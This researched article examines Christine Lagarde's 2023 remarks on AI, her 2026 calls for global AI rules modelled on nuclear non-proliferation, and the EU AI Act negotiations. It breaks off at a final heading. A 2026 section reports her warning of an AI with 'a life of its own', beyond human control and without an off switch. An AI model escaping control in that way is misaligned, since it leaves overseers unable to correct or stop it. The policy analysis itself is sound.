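# Christine Lagarde's 2023 calls for regulating artificial intelligence

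## What Lagarde said about AI in 2023, and how it was reported

Christine Lagarde is a French lawyer and former finance minister who ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF) before she became President of the European Central Bank (ECB) in 2019. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, she spoke about AI in public at least twice. On 31 March she told students in Florence that the technology might get out of hand. On 25 August she told central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that it would probably destroy some jobs and create others. She did not call for urgent or global rules on either occasion, and no dated statement from 2023 in which she did so has surfaced, though she called for global rules in 2026.

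### Her offices and their limits

Lagarde is the first woman to lead the ECB, which sets monetary policy for the euro area and supervises its largest banks. After she spoke to its students in April 2023, École Polytechnique (2023) listed her earlier posts, including president of an American law firm, French finance minister and head of the IMF. She also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. The programme for the ESRB's November conference, *Financial stability challenges ahead* (2023), listed her in that role to give a recorded welcome.

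None of these posts lets her write AI law. In the EU, the European Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt it. The ECB can give an opinion on draft laws in its field, as it did on the reform of the EU's budget rules, but lawmakers need not follow it. The ESRB can issue non-binding warnings and recommendations. Her real leverage is over banks, because ECB supervisors can ask a bank how it manages the risks of the software it depends on, but they have no authority over the company that built it.

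Lagarde described these limits in her *Interview with Nikkei* (2023), which the Japanese newspaper conducted on 8 May. She said the ECB worked under "a combination of independence, narrow mandate and accountability". The EU treaty forbids political leaders from pressuring her and gives the bank a single objective, price stability. She answers to the European Parliament every quarter for how she pursues it.

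She went further on 27 November, when Michiel Hoogeveen, a member of the European Parliament, suggested that the ECB's statements on climate were pulling it into politics. The Parliament's transcript, *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (2023), records her reply that it was "not for us to debate decisions that have been made in trilogue". Trilogues are the talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law. She was talking about the green transition, but she mentioned the digital one in the same answer, and the AI Act was in trilogue that month. A central banker who takes this position can still voice concerns about a technology and say what she thinks the public wants, but she will be slow to tell lawmakers what to put in the law.

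### The arrival of ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, people were widely discussing AI because of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content on request. The best known was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, noted in a September 2023 speech, *Generative AI, productivity, the labour market, and choice behaviour*, that Google searches for "AI" had tripled worldwide since 2022. The European Business Review wrote that even sceptics now seemed to see ChatGPT's release as a turning point.

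A system like ChatGPT learns from an enormous body of text. It repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. When a user types a request, the model builds its answer in the same way, one fragment at a time. People in 2023 talked about control partly because no programmer writes the rules by which such a system answers, so its makers cannot find out what it will do just by reading the code.

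The need for so much text also created a legal problem in Italy. On 30 March 2023, the day before Lagarde's appearance in Florence, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, moved to restrict ChatGPT. The Garante objected, as quoted in the Università di Firenze's *IA generativa*, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train the algorithms behind the service. ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had dealt with the shortcomings. The Garante acted under existing data protection law and did not need the AI Act.

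Lagarde gave her answer the day after that order, so it is plausible that the student audience had ChatGPT in mind. The one published report of her answer mentions neither ChatGPT nor the Garante, so whether she was commenting on the order is a guess.

### Florence, 31 March 2023

Lagarde's host was the Osservatorio Permanente Giovani-Editori, an Italian organisation that runs "Young Factor", a financial education project for schools, with the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and UniCredit. The organisation's own account, *The President of the European Central Bank guest speaker at the Osservatorio* (2023), reports an audience of more than 400 students, with delegations from Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands as well as Italian students. The meeting was part of a series, *Nuovi incontri per il futuro* ("new meetings for the future"). Earlier guests came largely from the technology business,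 including Tim Cook of Apple, Eric Schmidt of Google and Jan Koum, the founder of WhatsApp, so a question about AI suited the series.

The Italian business news site FIRSTonline published the fullest report of the conversation. Lagarde arrived at Palazzo Corsini three days after a road accident that left her slightly injured. She talked about interest rates and bank failures, then about what she called the "permacrisis", the series of shocks from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine and the jump in energy prices. She told the students that Europeans had lost several illusions but had then coped far better than anyone expected, so there was no cause for pessimism. She moved on to climate change, dismissed cryptocurrencies in a sentence, and explained how far the ECB's plan for a digital euro had progressed.

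Lagarde then answered a question about AI. According to FIRSTonline, she saw a risk that "this extraordinary innovation will get out of hand" and said it was "essential to overcome the risk" because "people want to control their own destiny" rather than let an algorithm govern it. FIRSTonline reports no more of her answer and does not give the wording of the question or say who asked it.

Lagarde's answer combines two worries. One is that the technology will escape control, and the other is that software will end up making decisions about people's lives, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. She spelled out the second, which was a familiar concern long before ChatGPT. In her reported words, she did not refer to machines with aims of their own or to human extinction, both of which soon became common topics in the 2023 debate. She also called the technology an extraordinary innovation,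 which suggests she did not want it stopped.

Lagarde's remark was a call for regulation only by inference. The natural guess is that she meant lawmakers should do the overcoming, since she is a lawyer who has spent much of her career in public institutions and she was speaking in the middle of an EU legislative process. But in the reported answer she named no law or institution. She also set no deadline, since "essential" expresses how much something matters, not how soon it must happen. Her appeal to what "people want" could support a European law or a worldwide treaty equally well.

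FIRSTonline's exact wording may also be unreliable. Its English report is a translation, apparently by a machine, since it calls Lagarde "he" in several places. No Italian original or recording of the AI answer has come to light. "Overcome the risk" is odd English, and she may have meant either averting the danger altogether or merely managing it.

Bloomberg's *ECB's Lagarde says core inflation still significantly too high* (2023) quoted other parts of the meeting directly in English, which provides a check on FIRSTonline's wording. In Bloomberg's version, the ECB's rate increases are "beginning to work" and underlying inflation is "significantly too high". In FIRSTonline's, they are "starting to work" and it is "still too high". FIRSTonline also has Lagarde attributing to Italy the inflation figures that Bloomberg gives for the euro zone (6.9% overall and 5.7% for the core measure, which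 excludes energy and food). FIRSTonline therefore conveys her general meaning but does not always preserve adverbs and details. Its report of her AI answer is good evidence that she voiced a worry about control, but its wording is a poor guide to how strongly she put it.

### What the press made of it

Lagarde said very little about AI in 2023. Bloomberg's story covered inflation, interest rates and the health of European banks, but not AI. The Irish Times ran the Bloomberg text in Dublin as *Lagarde says core inflation still 'significantly' too high* (2023), and Daily Maverick (2023) published the same inflation story in South Africa. Francesco Canepa (2023) filed a single sentence for Reuters, on core inflation.

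The choice is easy to understand. Euro zone figures for March had just shown headline inflation falling by the most on record while core inflation reached an all-time high. Lagarde, whose bank sets interest rates, was talking about both, and traders act on such remarks within seconds. A general comment about algorithms, made to teenagers near the end of a long conversation, does not move bond prices.

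The organisers' accounts also leave out Lagarde's remarks on AI, although earlier guests had come from Apple and Google. The Osservatorio's account leads with her praise for an idea of its president, Andrea Ceccherini: a regular EU survey of how much citizens know about economics and finance. *Lagarde agrees with Ceccherini* (2023), on Ceccherini's personal website, gives the same account.

The remaining article, in FIRSTonline, is roughly a thousand words long, with about fifty on the AI answer. It opens with interest rates, and the answer appears near the end, under a subheading about cryptocurrencies. No headline in any of this coverage mentioned the remark. Saying that the ECB's president demanded AI regulation in Florence goes beyond both her words and the coverage.

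### Her other remarks that year

The Jackson Hole speech is a much firmer source because the ECB published the full text. In *Policymaking in an age of shifts and breaks* (2023), delivered on 25 August at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium, Lagarde argued that the economic regularities central banks rely on might be breaking down. She discussed AI under the first of her three shifts, changes in the labour market. She said the spread of remote work was now "dovetailing with the generative AI revolution", which, like earlier technological revolutions, was likely to both destroy and create jobs.

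Lagarde cited an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that over a quarter of jobs in advanced economies depend on skills machines could easily take over. But she also cited ECB research which found that occupations more exposed to AI had increased their share of employment in most European countries over the previous decade. She took this to refute the idea that AI "will necessarily lead to a decline in employment". Nearly all of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the finding concerns earlier and narrower kinds of AI, and a growing share for some occupations does not show what happens to total employment. The finding does refute the claim that AI must always reduce employment, which is all Lagarde used it for.

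Lagarde ended the speech by asking central banks for clarity, flexibility and humility. She did not mention AI regulation or the fear of losing control. Five months after Florence, she was treating AI as one more force reshaping labour supply, on a level with working from home.

Press coverage gave AI about as much weight as the speech did. Axios' *In Jackson Hole, central bankers see old economic models failing* (2023) listed AI among the shifts Lagarde had named, next to remote work and before climate change. Gulf Today's *Global economic transformation risks fuelling inflation Lagarde* (2023) focused its headline on inflation and summarised this part of her argument as "profound changes" in the labour market.

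On other occasions, Lagarde could have talked about AI but did not. Her prepared remarks in New York that spring, for the Council on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Christine Lagarde*, were about a world economy splitting into rival blocs, and the technology she discussed was payment systems and digital currencies. According to École Polytechnique's account of her April visit, she spoke about the "digital revolution" with the digital euro as the example. She did not mention AI in the Nikkei interview in May or in her *Interview with La Tribune Dimanche* (2023) in October.

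Lagarde's opening statement to the European Parliament's economic committee on 5 June, published as *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2023), covered only growth, inflation and financial stability. Agence Europe headlined its report of the hearing *MEPs debate inflation and greening of monetary institute's balance sheet* (2023). AI did not come up at her hearings on 25 September or 27 November either. In November a member credited her with a recent call for more regulation, but he was referring to cryptocurrencies.

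At the September hearing, Gunnar Beck, a German member, pressed Lagarde on whether a digital euro would protect privacy. In the European Parliament's transcript, she replies that Europeans who had answered the ECB's surveys did not want a "programmable currency", one where "somebody else elsewhere would decide what they can buy". This is close to what she had told the students in Florence about algorithms. Both times, she described the danger of a digital system taking choices away from its users. That makes the Florence answer look more like part of a settled view of digital technology than a passing reaction to ChatGPT, though two remarks are a small sample.

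Lagarde also gave interviews in 2023 to Le Figaro, La Provence and the German news programme tagesschau. If she mentioned AI rules in any of them, this account would need to change.

### Later labels

Later descriptions of her position were stronger. In November 2025 the trade publication Central Banking called her "a former AI sceptic" in *Lagarde says talk of AI bubble misses 'bigger picture'*, which reported on a speech in Bratislava where she urged EU countries to remove obstacles to adopting AI. If "sceptic" means someone who doubts that AI will matter much to the economy, neither of her 2023 remarks fits, since she called it an extraordinary innovation in March and a revolution in August. What she said in Florence does fit if the word means someone uneasy about where the technology might lead, and she could still have been uneasy in 2025 while wanting Europe to use AI more.

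On 17 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), Lagarde warned that AI could set off dangerous financial crises and proposed governing it globally on the model of the Cold War's non-proliferation agreements, which limit the spread of nuclear weapons. When she spoke to students in Florence a little over three years earlier, she had expressed concern about algorithms but had not proposed a treaty.

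## The case for international rules, and the comparisons with banking, crypto and nuclear arms

Lagarde set out her reasoning for international rules in Paris on 4 December 2023, in a speech about how countries govern things jointly that did not mention AI. She asked for such rules on AI in June, October and November 2026. Together, the speech and the requests make a good case that no country can manage the risks of advanced AI alone. She has said much less about how anyone would check that a government was keeping its promises, and the comparison with nuclear arms is weak on that point.

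Lagarde herself drew the comparison with nuclear arms. Banks and cryptocurrencies came up in the same Florence conversation as AI, but she did not offer either as a model for AI rules.

### Why states accept common rules

In *Governance at a turning point*, a speech to the French learned society Académie des sciences morales et politiques, Lagarde (2023) started from the idea that governments cooperate, and accept limits on their own freedom, to achieve goals they cannot reach alone. Her examples were opening markets to each other and jointly banning a product or practice to protect the "global commons", the things all countries share, such as the climate.

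Cooperation then creates its own risks. A country that opens its market can lose out to a partner that cheats, and trouble in one country's banks can spread to another's. Somebody therefore has to set the "rules of the game" in advance and make sure everyone follows them. The more closely countries are tied together, the more authority they have to hand over. In the late 1980s, European governments extended their common market to services and capital. This made it easier for harmful products and financial trouble to cross borders, so the governments also strengthened the regulators. They moved banking supervision to the European level only much later, after a financial crisis had shown why it was needed.

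Lagarde then asked what form the authority should take. Governments can agree on rules that each applies at home, or they can set up a common institution. Rules are easier to accept because national governments keep their power, but Lagarde thought that rigid rules, though credible, break when circumstances change, while flexible ones survive but commit governments to little. Her example was the exchange rate mechanism, which from the 1970s held European currencies close to fixed central rates, at first allowing them to move no more than 2.25% either way. Speculation and growing capital flows strained that band, and by 1993 governments had widened it to 15%. At that point, she said, the system had lost all credibility as a reference.

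In her view, an institution escapes the trade-off if the law sets its goal and leaves it free to choose the means. The EU treaty requires the ECB to keep prices stable and gives it discretion over its tools. The bank could therefore launch a €1.85 trillion purchase programme in the pandemic, which no earlier rule had provided for, while staying within limits the EU's Court of Justice had set.

This seems too generous to institutions. The ECB's discretion is credible partly because anyone can compare the inflation figures with its 2% target every month. A body with the same freedom but a vaguer goal might be less credible than a plain rule. Lagarde admitted that creating institutions takes a lot of political capital, and she pointed to voluntary schemes as a fallback, such as the framework a task force drew up for companies to disclose climate-related financial risks.

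She also explained why international bodies were losing support. They are not elected, so people accept them only as long as they look expert and impartial. Financial crises had damaged their reputation for expertise. As for impartiality, China and other rising powers thought the existing bodies favoured their main stakeholders, while the older powers thought the newcomers did not intend to play fair. Climate agreements had made little difference to global emissions, which suggested to her that international governance was falling short "even in areas of clear common interest". Anyone citing the speech in support of an AI treaty needs to address these problems.

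### The argument applied to AI

Lagarde did not give this example in Paris, but suppose one country requires developers to test whether each powerful model can break into computer networks, and to withhold any that can. A company in a second country skips the tests and releases its model, and criminals use it to attack hospitals in the first country. The first country's rule has delayed its own companies by months without preventing the attack.

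An invented example shows when an agreement would help. Each of two countries gains 3 points by letting its developers skip the tests, but each untested release takes 2 points from both countries. If both test, both end at 0. If only one skips, it ends at +1 and the other at −2. If both skip, each gains 3, loses 4 and ends at −1. Each country does better by skipping whatever the other does, but both would do better under an agreement that they both kept, which would leave them at 0. If each release took 4 points from both countries, a country would lose by skipping even when it skipped alone, so both would test without a treaty. If each release took 1 point, both would come out ahead by skipping, and neither would want a treaty. Common rules therefore matter most between these two cases, when the danger is serious but each government still thinks it gains by taking the risk.

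The rest of her argument is harder to apply to AI. Each country would be tempted to sign an agreement and then quietly skip the tests, so someone would have to check compliance. A fixed rule, such as one covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, would be clear but would soon become outdated as developers learned to build capable models with less. This is a reason to prefer an institution that can revise its tests. But "keep AI safe" is a far vaguer goal than a 2% inflation target, and the institution would need staff as expert as the companies' own and enough independence from the American and Chinese governments for both to accept its findings.

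### Banks

Lagarde began her comparison with banking by praising European supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology start-ups, had collapsed three weeks before the Florence meeting. According to FIRSTonline, she told the students that only 13 or 14 US banks had to meet the capital requirements and hold enough liquidity (money they can get at quickly), whereas in Europe "we" ran stress tests on 2,000.

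Neither figure is accurate as stated. Every American bank with insured deposits has to meet some minimum capital ratio, so 13 or 14 cannot be the number of banks with capital rules. She probably meant banks subject to the full version of the international standards, which US regulators reserve for the largest banks, but no known official count matches her number. Two thousand is roughly the number of banks in the euro area's supervisory system, but the ECB directly supervises only a little over a hundred of them, and national authorities supervise the rest. She was still right that Europe applies the international standards to far more of its banks than the US does.

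Those standards come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose agreements have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law. National supervisors (or the ECB) enforce the rules, and they inspect a bank's balance sheet to see how much capital it has against possible losses and how much cash it could raise in a run. A country that applies the rules loosely faces no formal penalty, though foreign regulators and lenders may be more wary of its banks.

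The American exemptions that Lagarde criticised also show how a country can weaken international rules. The United States helped write the Basel standards but exempted most of its banks from the strictest parts, including Silicon Valley Bank, which was exempt from the main liquidity rule. An AI agreement built the same way would let the country with the most advanced AI companies decide which of them to exempt. Strict rules do not guarantee safety either. Less than two weeks before Lagarde spoke, the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency takeover of Credit Suisse, even though the bank met its capital requirements.

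Lagarde later identified a limit to the banking approach. *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy* (Lagarde, 2024), her opening speech at the ESRB's conference in September 2024, discussed how AI could affect the whole financial system. If a few companies supplied everybody's AI, one failure could hit many banks at once, and banks relying on similar systems might all buy or sell together. She recalled a faulty software update that July that disrupted over eight million Windows devices worldwide. "Larger buffers are not always the right answer," she said. A capital buffer covers a loss after it has happened, but it does little for a bank whose systems have stopped working and nothing for a hospital with the same supplier.

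Stress tests transfer better to AI. By June 2026, according to The Next Web, the ECB had tested 109 banks against a scenario of a severe cyberattack using AI, and most of the weaknesses it found had been addressed. Regulators could similarly test how AI models handle difficult situations before they arise in practice. The ECB's exercise, though, tested the potential victims of an attack, not the companies that build the models.

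### Crypto-assets

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022. Soon afterwards, Lagarde told the European Parliament's economic committee that regulating crypto was an "absolute necessity", as reported in Forkast's *Further crypto regulation 'absolute necessity' following FTX collapse*. Parliament had not yet passed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), the EU's rules for crypto-assets and the firms that deal in them. Lagarde said MiCA put Europe "ahead of the pack" but was only one step, and that "there will have to be a MiCA II" covering more of the industry.

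By then Lagarde had already seen regulators stop Diem, a digital currency planned by Facebook's owner, Meta. According to Forkast, she cited it as a case where the ECB had managed to keep some companies from taking part. Four months later, she told the Florence students to forget cryptocurrencies, which she called "a stupid risk".

Under MiCA, a firm needs a licence to offer crypto services to the public in the EU. National authorities check that it meets the conditions and can withdraw the licence. Countries outside the EU have no obligations under MiCA, but their firms cannot freely seek customers in the EU without a licence. The great attraction of this kind of regime is that Europe can run it without anyone else's consent. The AI Act also relies on control of access to the European market.

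MiCA offers one useful idea for regulating AI, which is that lawmakers can start with an incomplete law and expect to write another. Lagarde was asking for a second MiCA before the first had passed. MiCA's weakness as a model is that a licence mainly protects customers. People who never bought crypto lost little when FTX failed, but an AI system used to attack a power grid harms people who have never used it, and the company that built it may have no European customers. Lagarde also viewed the two technologies differently. She would have been content for the students to leave crypto alone, but she called AI an extraordinary innovation, and it is harder to write rules for a technology one wants to keep.

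### What she asked for in 2026

Lagarde spoke at a summit on AI and work in Venice on 17 June 2026, according to the programme for COTEC Europe's *Rethinking work in the age of AI* (2026). The nuclear comparison in that speech rests on a paraphrase by The Next Web, which does not quote her words. In the passages it does quote, she mainly urged Europe to get ready: "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations." Il Sole 24 Ore's *Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI* quotes her as saying that access to the most advanced models had been cut off for 90 minutes the previous weekend. She also said that Europe depended on a handful of companies in one country.

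Her speech of 1 October, which she gave in Frankfurt as chair of the ESRB and the ECB published as *Where AI risks meet* (2026), is better evidence. A report in Turkish, Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, quotes the comparison directly. Lagarde said that dealing with ever more powerful models would take global cooperation, and that there were precedents in history. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing but still agreed to limit their own nuclear capabilities and worked to stop the weapons from spreading. She thought it would be short-sighted of the Americans, as leaders in the race, to see a global agreement as a way of slowing them down, because they too needed to protect critical systems and keep the technology from malicious users. In terms of the invented numbers above, she was arguing that the United States had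 underestimated its own losses.

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lagarde, su AI serve un quadro di regole internazionali* quotes her, in Italian, on 5 November as hoping for an international framework as soon as possible and in any case "before we find ourselves facing an accident". She wanted the United States and China to take part. She described the danger as an AI with "a life of its own", beyond human control and with no off switch, and gave the example of an air traffic control system that a malicious person causes to escape control. She said the companies themselves were in many ways asking governments to "protect us from ourselves". The host was an organisation of Andrea Ceccherini, who had also hosted her in Florence in 2023. These remarks fit the description of an urgent call for global AI rules, but she made them more than three and a half years after the Florence meeting.

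### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Lagarde's October wording combines two kinds of agreement that worked differently. In one kind, the superpowers limited their own arsenals. The first such deal, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and each side counted the other's silos by satellite. No higher authority enforced the deal. Each government kept to the limits because it could see the other doing so, and could resume building if the other cheated.

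The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member promises not to acquire the bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track uranium and plutonium, which is feasible because a bomb needs kilograms of material that is hard to make and gives off radiation. The agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. States outside the treaty have been treated very differently. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and India now buys nuclear fuel abroad. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has been under heavy sanctions since.

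An AI model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy in hours onto drives that fit in a bag, while the owner keeps the original. Inspectors who found the file would have to test it to learn what it could do, and tests can miss abilities. The best reply is that inspectors should count the hardware instead. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town, and these buildings are visible in satellite images, much as missile silos were. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder and would need inspectors inside, or monitoring devices that both sides trusted.

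Counting hardware also comes too late once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall the copies. Roytburg (2026) reported in September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. The superpower half of Lagarde's comparison therefore holds up better than the non-proliferation half, which made the headline in June. Two governments might plausibly monitor each other's largest data centres, but stopping the spread of finished models looks much less likely to work.

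Non-proliferation would also be awkward for Europe. The treaty allowed some countries to have nuclear weapons and barred the rest, promising them help with peaceful nuclear energy in return. In an AI version, Europe would probably be among the countries barred. Yet in the October speech, according to Anadolu Ajansı, Lagarde warned that geopolitical tension could suddenly cut Europe off from the leading models, which come from the United States and China. Bentzien (2026), in *Beschränkter Zugang zu US-KI-Modellen problematisch*, reported the same day that she saw a problem in the limits US authorities had placed on European companies' access to US models. A treaty she could recommend to Europeans would have to guarantee access as well as restraint, and the reports of her speeches do not show her asking for such a treaty.

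Other writers would drop the nuclear comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers a comparison with disease. This fits the copying problem better, since a germ also spreads without anyone's permission, and it would shift the effort from counting weapons to reporting outbreaks early. But it fits Lagarde's purpose less well, because she needed an example of bitter rivals restraining themselves, as they did in the Cold War.

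### New technology, old rivals

In June 2023 Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the IMF, doubted that existing models of regulation would be enough for AI. She said it might need an "entirely new" approach, according to Central Banking's *AI may demand 'entirely new' regulatory approach*, and could pose "severe and even existential" risks if people handed over control of critical systems in areas such as medicine and infrastructure. Lagarde had given a much milder answer in Florence two months earlier. If Gopinath was right, comparisons with banking, crypto and nuclear arms could mislead by making AI seem more familiar than it is.

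Lagarde could reply that her Paris argument concerns who should decide and under what mandate, and leaves the methods open. Nobody had written rules for the ECB's pandemic programme in advance either. That answers Gopinath's point about methods, but an institution still needs a goal that others can check it against, and nobody has yet agreed on one for AI.

Rivalry between the United States and China is the more practical obstacle. Hopes for a global approach depend on the two cooperating, and each sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But Roytburg reported that the two governments held talks on AI that September, even while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Lagarde's answer, drawn from the Cold War, is that rivals can agree on limits while they compete. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will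 never trust each other on AI* (2026) similarly argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. That seems right, since the missile treaties used satellites to verify compliance instead of relying on trust, but it means Lagarde's answer works only if the verification problem can be solved for AI.

Lagarde wants a framework in place before an accident, but most of her own examples are of rules that followed a crisis. Europe centralised banking supervision after a financial crisis, and she called further crypto rules an absolute necessity after FTX collapsed. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first nuclear agreements after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. In Paris, Lagarde said that all supranational governance had grown out of an era of open conflict and failures to cooperate. Her 2024 speech does include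 one good counterexample. That August, an American standards agency had finalised encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, well before anyone had built one able to break the old methods. But new encryption protects whoever adopts it, whatever their rivals do, while a limit on AI development would require the leading countries to give up part of their lead.

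## The AI Act debate, and whether regulation holds Europe back

The European Union moved to regulate AI without waiting for an international agreement. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and national governments settled its terms in December 2023, after a dispute over the models behind systems like ChatGPT. Lagarde is not known to have taken part in that dispute. Since 2025, though, she has warned repeatedly that Europe is adopting AI too slowly, and she counts regulation among the causes. These warnings partly conflict with her earlier calls to regulate AI, but less than they first appear to, because most of her complaints are about rules that differ between countries.

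### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. It bans a few uses outright, such as "social scoring" of citizens and subliminal manipulation (Piquard, 2023, *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l'IA*, Le Monde). It allows "high-risk" uses, including sorting CVs and deciding on bank loans, but developers must keep errors and discriminatory bias low, check the quality of their training data, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. For chatbots, the Act requires only that users know they are dealing with a machine. It places almost no requirements on spam filters and most other software.

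If a company sells a bank one program that scores loan applicants and another that filters its email, it therefore has heavy obligations for the first and almost none for the second, even if both work the same way internally.

This design assumes that a developer knows what a system is for, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT can both write poems and rank job applicants. In *Generative AI defies Regulatory Attempts* (2023), an interview published by the French think tank IRIS, the economist Rémi Bourgeot argued that regulation focused on uses was "doomed to run behind technological developments". He wanted lawmakers to concentrate on the data that goes into the models.

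Bourgeot overstated the problem. A law can hold a bank responsible for scoring loans with a chatbot, whatever use the chatbot's makers intended. The harder case is bias from training data that the bank has never seen and cannot correct. The 2021 draft did not handle this case well, and in 2023 the negotiators argued over how much responsibility to shift to the model's developer.

### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

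The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted binding duties for every developer of a "foundation model", then the usual name for a general-purpose model. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register the model in an EU database. Those making generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

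By late October negotiators were moving towards a compromise that would put obligations only on the most important models. According to Piquard, they were considering thresholds based on the computing power used in training, or on the number of EU users or business customers. Adrienne Williams of DAIR, an AI ethics research organisation, regretted that this diluted the Parliament's version. The French digital industry lobby Numeum thought even the compromise might become a dangerous straitjacket for innovation, and President Emmanuel Macron and the French start-up Mistral AI shared that worry.

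In November France, Germany and Italy went further and opposed binding duties on the models themselves. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. They argued that the danger comes from how people use a model, which the Act already covered, and that lawmakers should not write untested rules into law for a technology changing this fast. There was also an industrial reason, since Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were trying to compete with far larger American rivals, and a compliance department takes up a much bigger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's.

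On 26 November, Italian AI researchers and well-known foreign colleagues appealed to the Italian government. In *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues (2023) argued that leaving generative models unregulated would hurt European business. Most of the models came from large companies outside Europe, while many of the firms building products on them were small and European. Unless the Act placed duties on the model developers, those small firms would carry the whole burden of complying with it, though they had no control over the models in their products. The researchers rejected voluntary codes because nobody can be punished for breaking them, and asked for rules that were "lean but certain".

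The researchers had the better argument about responsibility. A small company that rents access to an American model cannot inspect its training data, so a law that puts obligations only on the small company regulates the wrong party. The three governments had a point about cost, but a size threshold would address much of it, and the negotiators were already considering one.

The agreement reached on 8 December, after three days of talks, used such a threshold. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Developers also have to document the model for regulators and for companies building on it, though many open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and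 protect the models against theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion values trained on 10 trillion fragments would take 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. With 500 billion values and the same text, the total would be 3 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

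The AI Act kept the codes but changed their role. A developer can follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies, but it must meet its duties whether or not it follows one. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Lagarde and the ECB's opinion

No 2023 remark by Lagarde on the AI Act has been found, but she gave many speeches and interviews that year, so this is only weak evidence that she made none. She spoke about Europe's capital markets on 17 November, the same week as the three governments' paper, and later cited that speech when arguing that a shortage of venture capital makes it harder for Europe to build its own models. Her worry in Florence about algorithms governing people's lives fits the Act's high-risk list well, though she named no law in her reported answer.

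The ECB had already published a formal legal opinion on the Commission's draft on 29 December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. Lagarde signed it, as the president signs all such opinions, but it states the position of the bank's Governing Council and doesn't show what she personally thinks about AI.

The ECB asked for a narrower rule on credit scoring. The draft defined AI so broadly that it included statistical methods banks had used for decades. One of them, logistic regression, multiplies facts such as income and missed payments by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. A loan officer can read the weights and see why an applicant scored badly. The ECB wanted lawmakers to keep such simple techniques out of the high-risk category, provided that people supervised them and they had only a minor effect on the assessment. It also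 suggested delaying the credit-scoring duties until the Commission had specified how to comply.

The ECB asked lawmakers to clarify that national authorities, not the ECB itself, would carry out the Act's checks. Those checks protect people's health, safety and rights, whereas the ECB's job is to make sure banks stay sound. The ECB also asked lawmakers to consider an independent AI authority for the whole EU.

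On supervision, the final Act is fairly close to the ECB's opinion. National financial supervisors oversee high-risk AI at banks and pass on to the ECB any information relevant to its work. Credit scoring stayed on the high-risk list, with an exception for detecting fraud, though lawmakers narrowed the definition of AI. In the opinion, the ECB asked for workable rules that it would itself have to work under, and did not discuss machines escaping control.

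### The Act since 2024

The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans started in February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code of practice for those models, while Meta refused. The Commission's power to fine model developers was to begin in August 2026, along with most of the duties on high-risk systems.

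On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. TechCentral.ie's *ECB President Lagarde warns slow adoption of AI could harm Europe* (2025) attributed the proposal to growing concern among businesses and governments about the effect of regulation. The proposal also covered privacy law, and privacy advocates objected that it would weaken safeguards for Europeans' data.

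Negotiators for the Parliament and national governments reached a provisional deal on the AI part in May 2026, subject to formal adoption. The deal moved the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. It left the main duties on the most powerful models in place.

### What Lagarde thinks is holding Europe back

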